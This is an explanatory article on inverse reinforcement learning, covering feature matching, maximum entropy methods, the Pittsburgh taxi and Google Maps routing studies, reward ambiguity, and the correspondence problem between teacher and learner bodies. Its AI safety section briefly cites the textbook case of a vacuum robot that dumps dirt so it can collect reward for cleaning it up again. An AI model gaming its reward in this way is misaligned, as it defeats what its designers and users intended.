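# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations and the correspondence problem between teacher and learner bodies

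## What it means to learn a goal by watching

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour, and the name also covers the methods for solving it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour and estimates the reward. It is mainly used to teach machines. A person demonstrates a task, and the machine estimates the goal from what it recorded, then pursues that goal itself.

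A second difficulty arises when the teacher and learner have different bodies. A robot arm has no human hand, and its camera does not detect everything that human eyes and skin do. A film of a person at work does not determine which robot movement counts as "the same" as a given human one. Researchers who study imitation call this the correspondence problem.

In a simple example, a person clears crumbs from a kitchen table while a robot with a two-finger gripper watches through a camera. The person is the teacher, the robot is the learner, and each recorded run of the task is a demonstration. On some days the teacher wipes the table with a cloth, and on others she picks up the crumbs with her fingers. The robot has to use these recordings to clean a table itself.

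*Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) argues that manufacturers cannot program a household robot for every home in advance, because each home has its own layout and rules (for example, a red-handled knife that must stay out of the dishwasher because it rusts). It adds that most owners cannot write code. But they can show a robot what they do.

### States, actions and rewards

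Most work on IRL describes the teacher with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) call it the most popular model by far.

A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the crumbs are, where the hand is, and whether it holds the cloth. An action is what the agent does next, such as reaching for the cloth or pinching a crumb. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. They depend on the body as well as the table, since a pinch that works for human fingers may fail for a metal gripper. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

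The reward R attaches a number to each state, or to each pair of a state and an action. Since an agent usually has to act many times before a task is done, the model adds the rewards up over time, and it counts later ones for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t of its face value. The value of a policy π from a starting state is then the expected discounted sum of rewards,

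$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0, \pi\right].$$

The expectation is there because both the dynamics and the policy may involve chance. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Suppose each crumb on a table gives an agent a reward of −1 at every time step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent can spend one step fetching a cloth and then clear everything with a single wipe, or it can remove one crumb per step with its fingers. With ten crumbs, the cloth gives −10 in the first step and a discounted −9 in the second, for a value of −19, while fingers give about −41. With only two crumbs, fingers (−2.9) are better than the cloth (−3.8). The same reward therefore leads the agent to wipe a messy table but pick crumbs off a nearly clean one, and these behaviours would look quite different on camera.

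### Working back from behaviour to reward

In Arora and Doshi's formal definition, the learner is given a set of demonstrated trajectories and the whole decision process except the reward, and has to find the reward that best explains the trajectories. This also requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the teacher's reward produces the teacher's actions. The simplest assumption is that the teacher always takes the best action available.

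Suppose the robot has recorded the teacher wiping away ten crumbs and, on another day, picking up two. One candidate reward gives 1 for every step in which the cloth touches the table. It fits the first recording, but an optimal teacher with this reward would have fetched the cloth on the second day too, so it is ruled out. The candidate that subtracts 1 per crumb fits both days. IRL methods rule out candidates in this way over very large sets, usually by searching for the weights on a list of features instead of testing rewards one by one. More than one candidate normally remains. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any recording because it makes every policy optimal.

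The elimination used the teacher's dynamics, which matters whenever her body differs from the robot's. If the robot's gripper needed five steps to lift a crumb and the robot assumed the same of the teacher, picking up two crumbs would be worth about −10.6, against −3.8 for the cloth. Her behaviour on the second day would then look like a bad mistake, or like evidence that she dislikes the cloth. Arora and Doshi's definition explicitly uses the observed agent's dynamics. They also assume that the learner observes every trajectory perfectly, which is rarely possible with a camera above a kitchen table.

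The main alternative, behaviour cloning, does not infer a reward. It treats the recordings as pairs of states and the actions the teacher took in them, and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it can work well. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that learned to steer a vehicle from human driving, as one of its successes. ALVINN also exposed the method's standard weakness, which is that small errors could carry the network into situations for which it had no training. Human drivers never stray far from the road, so the recordings contained no examples of how to get back to it.

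*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes IRL as a shift of focus from replicating behaviour to uncovering the reward or constraints behind it. The usual argument for this shift is that rewards transfer better than policies. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) held that the reward, not the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi explain that a policy fits one set of dynamics, so even a small change, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make it useless with no obvious way to repair it. The reward stays the same, so the learner can use it to plan new actions under the new conditions.

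In the kitchen, a cloned policy would reproduce a wiping motion that a two-finger gripper may be unable to perform. A robot that had estimated "crumbs on the table are bad" could look for a method that suits its gripper, perhaps pushing the crumbs over the edge into a bin. It could equally push them onto the floor, because the teacher never dropped anything and so the demonstrations gave the estimated reward no term for the floor. A learned goal therefore carries over to new situations provided that the estimate includes what matters in them. Many IRL methods also require more computation because they have to solve a reinforcement learning problem repeatedly while they search for the reward.

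### From control engineering to AI safety

Engineers posed the inverse question well before computer scientists did. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a given control law, a fixed rule by which a controller responds to the state of a machine, and looked for all the performance measures for which that law is optimal. He solved the problem for linear systems with a single control variable. Thirty years later, according to the McGill slides, Boyd and colleagues characterised the general linear case with quadratic costs. Engineers working for NASA applied the same idea to people, assuming that a human operator at manual controls was optimising something and trying to compute what it was. Economists study a related problem in revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification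 in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), work on eliciting preferences typically looks at single decisions, while IRL looks at long sequences of them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the question to the machine learning community in 1998, partly with models of human and animal behaviour in mind, where nobody can observe the reward directly. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng first formulated it in terms of Markov decision processes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* names two uses: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Its three algorithms cover both a fully known policy and the more realistic case of a finite set of observed trajectories. In an early application that drew wide attention, researchers estimated an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights,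 then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

AI safety researchers took an interest in inverse reinforcement learning because rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car that must let another car merge onto a motorway. A designer might give the car a reward of 1 for each action that brings the two speeds closer together and -1 for each action that drives them apart. This leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each addition needs its own weight and its own round of tuning. In a well-known textbook example with a worse outcome, a vacuum robot rewarded each time it cleans up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A table-clearing robot rewarded for each crumb it removes would have the same incentive.

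If people cannot write down what they want, perhaps a machine can infer it from what they do. Russell has suggested that robots might learn to respect human values this way, including rules too obvious for anyone to state, such as not cooking the family cat. This is much more ambitious than learning to fly a helicopter, and it requires more of the method. The forum post *IRL in General Environments* describes a problem that arises before any question about rewards. Typical algorithms assume a finite list of states, and often don't specify how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions or how to determine which actions were available. In a kitchen, for example, somebody has to decide that a certain patch of moving pixels is "reaching for the cloth".

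### Different bodies, different senses

The fullest early account of the correspondence problem comes from two researchers at the University of Hertfordshire. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, describe it roughly as follows. A learner observes behaviour that takes the teacher through a series of subgoals. It must find and carry out actions of its own, with a body that may be quite unlike the teacher's, that lead from a corresponding starting point through corresponding subgoals. (They also give a formal version, as a relation between the two agents' states and action sequences.)

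Nehaniv and Dautenhahn show that even two people's bodies can be matched in several ways. If someone facing you raises her left arm, you can raise your left arm or mirror her by raising your right. If she opens a container to get at the chocolate inside, you can unwrap it as carefully as she did or just get it open. With less similar bodies, the mapping becomes more abstract. In Louis Herman's experiments, dolphins used their pectoral fins to imitate a trainer's waving forearms and their tails to imitate the trainer's legs, although nobody had explained this mapping to them. A mapping can also be partial. A robot, which may not have legs, can copy a person's waving arms without any rule for the person's legs.

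The robot in the kitchen must overcome two differences between itself and the teacher, in body and in senses. The teacher can press a cloth flat with her palm, but the gripper has no palm, so some of her actions have no counterpart among the robot's. She also feels grit under her hand and wipes a patch that looks clean from above, and a robot that relies on an overhead camera records a wipe with no visible purpose. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn imagine a similar case, in which a bird learns to copy a dog whistle. A human listener without special equipment can hear neither the whistle nor the copy, and so cannot judge whether the copy is any good.

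*A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) sorts the ways of gathering examples, from remote control of the robot to imitation of a person. According to the DSD wiki's summary of the survey, correspondence depends on whether the data contain exactly the states and actions the teacher experienced, and on whether the robot itself would observe and execute those recorded states and actions. A roboticist can solve the second problem without solving the first. If the teacher guides the robot's gripper across the table by hand, the recorded motion is one the robot can make, but she may feel or see things that the robot does not record. She is also no longer doing the task in her own way, and she can steer only a few joints at once.

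IRL can handle a difference between bodies only if the reward is expressed in terms that make sense for both. A reward that counts crumbs qualifies, because both teacher and learner can change the number of crumbs, but a reward that scores the position of a palm does not. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) makes a broader claim: behaviour cloning fails when teacher and learner have different embodiments, whereas IRL resolves the correspondence implicitly, though it requires a lot of computation. This claim omits the step in which someone, or some earlier stage of training, puts the reward into shared terms and so supplies a good part of the mapping.

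Three questions therefore apply to any attempt to learn a goal by watching, whether the teacher is a taxi driver, an adult watched by an infant, or a stranger in an online video.

The researchers had to make assumptions about what the teacher could do and what she could see. They may also have assumed that she acted optimally, or that she made errors in some regular way.

*DIRIGENt* (2025), a paper on robot imitation, distinguishes copying the teacher's goals from copying her movements. IRL methods also differ in what they match between teacher and learner. According to *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), early methods matched feature expectations, the average discounted totals of chosen quantities such as crumbs left on the table, and a later one matched how often teacher and learner visit each pair of state and action. Models that score task progress directly do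 not require the learner to behave like the teacher at all.

Did an engineer write down the mapping between the teacher's and learner's bodies and senses, did a person supply it by labelling the data, or did a training process have to find it?

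## Pittsburgh taxi drivers: estimating a reward step by step

Taxi drivers are convenient first teachers because the difference between teacher and learner bodies hardly matters. A route planner that learns from them will send other cars over the same streets, where a left turn is the same action for both. The road map supplies the states, actions and dynamics, so only the reward has to be estimated, meaning how a driver weighs time against distance, or motorways against back streets. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated such a reward from Pittsburgh cab drivers in 2008, building on a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had tried on a simulated highway in 2004.

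### Matching features on a simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that they could write down a reward for good driving, although they could drive competently themselves. They assumed that the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer can list. Each state s has k features φ(s), which are numbers between 0 and 1. One of them might be 1 if the car has just hit another car, and another might be 1 whenever the car is in the middle lane. The reward is then

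$$R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s),$$

where the weights w* are unknown and their absolute values add up to at most 1.

Since the weights stay the same over time, they can move outside the discounted sum that defines the value of a policy π:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, w^* \cdot \phi(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right] = w^* \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \phi(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right] = w^* \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

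The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. The learner can estimate the teacher's feature expectations, μ_E, without knowing the weights, by averaging over the recorded trajectories.

An exact match is rarely possible, but a near match is enough. Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the teacher's. Then

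$$\left| w^* \cdot \mu_E - w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) \right| \;\le\; \lVert w^* \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mu_E - \mu(\pi) \rVert_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second step uses the limit on the weights, which keeps the length of w* at or below 1. The learner therefore does at most ε worse than the teacher on the true reward, which it never sees. Because the argument compares the learner only with the teacher, the teacher need not be optimal, but a careless teacher produces a learner that is about equally careless. The argument also assumes that the features capture the true reward. If they miss part of it, the learner's possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error this causes in any state.

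Abbeel and Ng search for such a policy with a loop:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise treat the weights as a reward, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it, compute that policy's feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

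Step 2 produces a guess at the teacher's reward, using the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classification tool, uses to separate two groups of points. The margin equals the distance between the teacher's feature expectations and those of the nearest mixture of the policies found so far, so the loop ends when some mixture comes close enough. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one of the policies at random at the start of each run and keeps to it. Alternatively, a person can look through the policies and choose one.

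Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always ends, and that with probability at least 1 − δ it performs within ε of the teacher if the number of recorded trajectories m satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of states, because the learner only has to estimate k averages. A learner that copies actions has to see what the teacher does in each kind of situation. In a test on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with rewards hidden in a few of its 64 regions, the method came close to the teacher's performance with far fewer trajectories than three methods that copied actions.

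In the highway simulation, the learner's car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and after 30 rounds of the loop they picked a policy by inspection. The styles ranged from "nice", which avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, to "nasty", which hit as many cars as possible.

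The learned policies resembled the demonstrations in every case. The nice driver spent 60% of the time in the right lane without hitting anyone, and the learned policy also spent 60% there and almost never hit anyone. For the nasty driver, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy. Abbeel and Ng could not score the results against a true reward because no one had written one down for these styles.

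Many of the learned weights looked sensible, with a penalty for collisions in the nice style and a bonus for them in the nasty one. In the fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored all other cars. The method still gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, although the driver had shown no preference between them. The difference reflects which earlier policies the loop had to rule out. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees only the learner's performance, not the weights.

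### From many matching policies to one distribution

Many policies can have the same feature expectations, so feature matching does not determine a single policy. Suppose a driver takes a 10-minute route on 73% of her trips and a 12-minute route on the other 27%, for an average of 10.54 minutes. If there is also an 11-minute route, a learner could take the 10-minute route 46% of the time and the 11-minute route 54% of the time. This also averages 10.54 minutes, so the learner matches the driver on travel time, the only feature, but gives zero probability to the 12-minute route she often takes.

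Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Among all the distributions that match the observed averages, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread. Any other choice would favour some routes without support from the data. For routes of 10, 11 and 12 minutes with an average of 10.54 minutes, the maximum entropy distribution gives probabilities of about 59%, 28% and 13%.

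The general form follows from a short calculation. Let ζ be a route and f_ζ its feature counts, such as its minutes, miles of motorway and left turns. Let f̃ be the average counts over the teacher's trips. The task is to maximise the entropy −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) while keeping Σ P(ζ) f_ζ equal to f̃ and the probabilities adding up to 1. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here θ for the features and λ for the total, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

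$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for P(ζ) gives

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

The multipliers θ now act as reward weights, and θ · f_ζ is the total reward of a route. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e, about 2.72. As a model of behaviour, this describes a teacher who usually picks a better route over a worse one but sometimes makes mistakes, which follow no other pattern.

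The weights still need values. Ziebart and colleagues choose those that make the recorded trips most probable. Averaged over trips, the log of that probability is

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde{f} - \log Z(\theta).$$

Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the feature counts that the model itself expects, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

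the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If the model's imaginary drivers make more left turns than the real ones, the weight on left turns goes down. The adjustments stop when the two sets of counts agree, which means that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to this learner too. When actions have certain outcomes, L has no lesser peaks for the search to get stuck on.

### Two routes, one number

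With only the 10-minute and 12-minute routes, the whole procedure fits on the back of an envelope. Let each minute cost θ, so that the probability of a route is proportional to exp(−θ × minutes). The probability of the shorter route is then

$$P(\text{short}) = \frac{e^{-10\theta}}{e^{-10\theta} + e^{-12\theta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\theta}}.$$

The driver takes the shorter route on 73% of her trips, so e^{2θ} must equal 0.73/0.27, or about 2.70. Half the natural logarithm of 2.70 is 0.497, so θ is about 0.5.

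Following the gradient gives the same θ. At θ = 0, the model takes each route half the time and averages 11 minutes, 0.46 more than the driver, so the penalty per minute has to rise. Raising θ by 0.46 makes the model take the shorter route 71.5% of the time and average 10.57 minutes. The remaining gap of 0.03 minutes raises θ to 0.49, and later steps are smaller. A search starting at θ = 1 would lower θ instead, because the model would take the shorter route 88% of the time, more often than the driver does.

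An estimate of 0.5 means that each extra minute multiplies a route's odds by about 0.61. The estimate also applies to trips the driver has never made, which a table of her past choices would not cover. For a new destination with routes of 15 and 20 minutes, the model predicts that she will take the faster one about 92% of the time.

However, the number combines how much a driver dislikes losing time with how well the driver judges which route is faster. A driver who hates every lost minute but often misjudges the routes could end up at 73%, and so could one who cares less but judges well. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make the general point in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a change in the scale of the reward can be indistinguishable from a change in the amount of noise in the choices.

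### Real maps and uncertain outcomes

The number of routes through a city grows exponentially with their length, so there are too many to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the expected feature counts with two sweeps over the map. The backward sweep starts at the destination and, for each road segment, sums the exponentiated rewards of all routes from there to the destination. Each segment's sum depends only on those of the segments that follow it, so the computer can calculate the sums step by step. The probability of each turn at a junction is its share of the total for all turns available there. The forward sweep then sends one imaginary car from the origin and divides it at each junction according to these shares. The fraction of the car that crosses each segment gives the expected counts.

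On this map, a given turn always leads to the same street. The formula has to change when an action can have several outcomes, because the teacher chooses the action but not its outcome. The 2008 method multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along it. Ziebart and colleagues presented this as an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour.

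The approximation fails when one option is risky, because it treats a random outcome as if the driver could choose it. Suppose θ is again 0.5 and she can take a road that always needs 12 minutes or a bridge that needs 6 or 18 minutes with equal probability. Both average 12 minutes. But the approximation averages the exponentials, and the exponential for a 6-minute crossing is so much larger than the others that the bridge receives a probability of 91%.

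In a follow-up paper, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, replaced the approximation with an exact recursion that averages over the outcomes inside the exponent. In the form that Tran and colleagues give, with the noise scale set to 1, it reads

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

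Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and V is a softened version of the best available value. The road and the bridge now get 50% each. The resulting method is called maximum causal entropy IRL. Tran and colleagues note that economists use the same recursion, which they call logit dynamic discrete choice, to model people making a series of decisions.

### Twenty-five drivers and 100,000 miles

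Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 3,000 hours and 100,000 miles. They fitted the sparse GPS points to the road map and split the traces at long stops into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

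The states were the more than 300,000 road segments on a map of Pittsburgh and its surroundings, and the actions were the 900,000 transitions between them. Each trip had its own destination, but Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the same weights applied to every trip and every driver. A route's 22 features counted its miles by road type, speed category and number of lanes, and its turns by type, from straight on to hard left. They did not include traffic, weather or the time of day. To save time, the researchers compared each recorded route with a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible one.

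They tested the result against three other approaches. The simplest predicts the fastest route from the speed of each road. Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the driver's route beat every alternative by a clear margin, which is a problem when drivers are imperfect and no such weights exist. The action-based model treats the driver as Boltzmann-rational at each junction, meaning she chooses a turn with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, assuming she takes the best route afterwards.

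This last model sounds almost the same as maximum entropy, but the two can give the same routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that branches off alone gets 50% and the others get 25% each. These percentages may differ on the way back from B to A. The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole routes, so each gets a third in both directions.

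| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | not applicable |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | not applicable |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | not applicable |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

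Maximum entropy scored best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant but fairly small. The fastest route alone matched 72% of the distance driven, since cab drivers mostly take a quick road to their destination whatever else they care about. The 22 learned weights added about 6 percentage points to that and about 10 points to the share of nearly complete matches. Two different behavioural models, with differently fitted weights, were about one point apart on distance.

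Because the model assigns a probability to every route, it can also be used to infer where a driver is going. Heading west is an unlikely way to start a trip to the east, so when a cab heads west, Bayes' rule shifts probability to destinations in the west. Ziebart and colleagues proposed using such predictions to warn drivers of trouble ahead without asking them for their route.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), let the drivers' preferences among roads vary with the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. According to the follow-up paper by Ziebart and colleagues, this model matched 82.6% of the distance overall and at least 90% of the distance on 61.0% of trips. Models that predicted each turn from the destination or from the last few road segments scored about 62% and 30% on these two measures. The improvement from adding these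 circumstances suggests that some of the original weights reflected traffic, so a driver who seemed to dislike a type of road may have disliked the queues on it.

### The same method on the world's roads

Fifteen years after the Pittsburgh study, Google applied these methods to a road network of 200 million segments. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, used 110 million training trips, taken over two weeks by people who had turned on navigation in the app. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments. The researchers called their work the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

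A learned reward has a practical advantage over a policy here because the same road costs work for every destination, whereas a policy would need separate turn probabilities for each one. Google can compute the costs once, store them, and run a fast search for the lowest-cost route whenever someone asks for directions.

Training was the hard part because IRL requires repeated planning. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions with a reward model for each, and merged road segments that had no junction between them. They also introduced an algorithm called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning. For the first H steps away from the recorded route, it spreads probability over all alternatives, as maximum entropy does. Beyond that, it assumes the driver takes the single best route, which takes much less computation.

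Setting H to infinity gives maximum entropy IRL, setting it to 1 gives the action-based model, and setting it to 0 gives maximum margin planning with the margin included in the reward. The Pittsburgh study's three IRL methods therefore correspond to different values of H. An H of 10 produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing the next stretch carefully and the rest only roughly, but they did not test this.

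The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. Google's existing method, which combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide. The learned reward matched 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the match rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24.1%.

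In the Google research blog post *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes (2023) describes both gains as global, but the paper's two-wheeler tests covered only nine metropolitan areas. Barnes also mentions live experiments in which users benefited, but gives no figures.

In the same nine areas, most of the improvement for cars came from changing the form of the reward, which grew from 3,900 parameters to about 360 million, rather than from the choice of IRL algorithm. The existing method matched 42.7% of car trips. The new algorithm matched 45.5% with a simple linear reward, 46.3% with a small neural network, 49.3% when every road segment had its own parameter, and 50.3% with the network and the individual parameters together. Maximum entropy IRL with this same combined reward was only about a quarter of a percentage point behind.

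Some of those parameters had little to do with anyone's preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map marked a road as private because it had a gate, and the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through, so training added a large positive reward to the gated segment. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable even though flexible posts blocked it, and training gave the blocked segment a large negative reward.

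These errors were about where a car can go, which is part of the dynamics. The method took the dynamics from the map as given, so it could change only the reward to fit the drivers' behaviour. The corrections improved the directions, but they do not show preferences, so a reward for a gate in Nottingham does not mean that people there like it.

No study of comparable size seems to have followed. Tran and colleagues list none in their review, which covers work up to August 2026. Another survey from the same month, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still names the Google study as a leading large-scale application, alongside a 2023 study of taxi trajectories by Zhao and Liang. Zhao and Liang used adversarial IRL, which learns the reward by training two networks against each other.

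Some newer work tries to make learned rewards easier to interpret. The survey describes a 2025 project in which Liang and colleagues fitted a standard economic choice model to a neural network's output to obtain readable preference parameters. But *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) observes that most learning-based route models still do not try to describe the costs a driver perceives on each road.

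### What a correct prediction says about the reward

A model that predicts unseen trips well is a compact summary of how similar drivers choose routes on the same roads. That may be enough for a route planner. If the features cover what drivers care about, a learner that matches the drivers' feature counts does about as well as they do by their own standards, even if its weights are wrong.

That guarantee applies to a learner that varies its routes as the drivers do. A planner that always picks the route with the highest estimated reward depends more on the estimate. In the two-route example, it would send everyone down the 10-minute route, which is an improvement only if the driver's 12-minute trips were mistakes.

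Google's travellers had navigation switched on, so many may have followed the app's suggestions. Tran and colleagues warn that routes selected by a platform may not reflect what the population prefers. They also list six reasons why a traveller might avoid a toll road: the price, a school deadline, having no access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion caused by other people. A sufficiently flexible reward can fit all six and still predict the detour, but it would then be a poor guide to what happens if the toll is abolished.

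Telling such explanations apart requires a change in conditions, or data in which the true reward is known. Tran and colleagues find little evidence of either kind from actual changes to transport systems. More trips of the same sort would not help, as the example of the driver with two routes shows. She may care moderately about time and choose somewhat carelessly, as θ = 0.5 implies. Or she may always take the faster route, and on 27% of days a traffic jam missing from the learner's data makes the route that usually takes 10 minutes slower than the other. Both explanations predict that she takes the 10-minute route on 73% of trips recorded under the same conditions. If the city permanently eliminated the jams, the first would still predict 73%, but the second would predict 100%.

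## Two rewards, one behaviour: why perfect demonstrations leave the reward open

Complete data do not always reveal what a teacher wants, although a complete record of Pittsburgh's traffic would settle whether the taxi driver was careless or avoiding jams. Even if the learner knows the teacher's policy exactly, knows the dynamics and has the right behavioural model, several rewards can fit equally well. A problem with three states is enough to show this, and to show that some of those rewards fail when the learner's body differs from the teacher's.

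### A lever and two rooms

A teacher stands next to a lever in a hallway (state s). Pushing it left (action a) takes her to room x, and pushing it right (action b) takes her to room y. Both rooms are absorbing, meaning she never leaves once she enters. The discount factor is 0.5.

Suppose her true reward is 1 for every step in room x and 0 for everything else. Once she is in x, her future is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. From the hallway she gets there one step later, so pushing left is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, while pushing right is worth 0.

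An alternative reward gives her 2 for pushing left, 0 for pushing right, −1 for every step in x and 0 for every step in y. This describes someone who enjoys pushing the lever left and puts up with an unpleasant room afterwards. Being in x is now worth −2, so pushing left is worth 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1, while pushing right is still worth 0.

Under both rewards, an optimal teacher pushes left and a Boltzmann-rational one pushes left about 73% of the time, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two rewards.

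Now suppose the lever works the other way round for the learner's body, so that a leads to y and b leads to x.

| Reward | Teacher: value of a | Teacher: value of b | Learner: value of a | Learner: value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternative | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

A learner with the true reward pushes right and reaches x, while one with the alternative reward pushes left and reaches y, where the true reward is zero. Behaviour cloning would make the same mistake, so in this case estimating a reward is no better than copying.

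### When is a policy optimal?

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterising all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This is easiest when the reward depends only on the state.

Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and V for the list of values under the teacher's policy π. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under π, and P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no departure from it leads to a better next state on average, that is, when P_πV is at least as large as P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives

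$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The zero reward passes the test for any policy, since it makes the left side zero. Any constant reward also passes, because every action then leads to equally good states. Multiplying a passing reward by a positive number, or adding two passing rewards, gives another reward that passes.

When the reward can depend on actions as well, the condition is that the teacher's action has the highest action value in each state. For the lever, with a discount factor of 0.5, this comes down to one inequality:

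$$r(s,a) + r(x) \;\ge\; r(s,b) + r(y).$$

It constrains four unknown numbers. The true reward satisfies it with 0 + 1 ≥ 0 + 0 and the alternative with 2 − 1 ≥ 0 + 0. (A learner that considered only state rewards would never have come up with the alternative, and researchers have tested this restriction on a simulated ant.)

To avoid degenerate answers, Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy beat other policies by as much as possible. This heuristic excludes the zero reward, but it cannot distinguish between the two lever rewards because pushing left beats pushing right by exactly 1 under both.

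### Moving value from one state to another

The alternative reward comes from a general recipe called potential shaping. Pick any number Φ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s),$$

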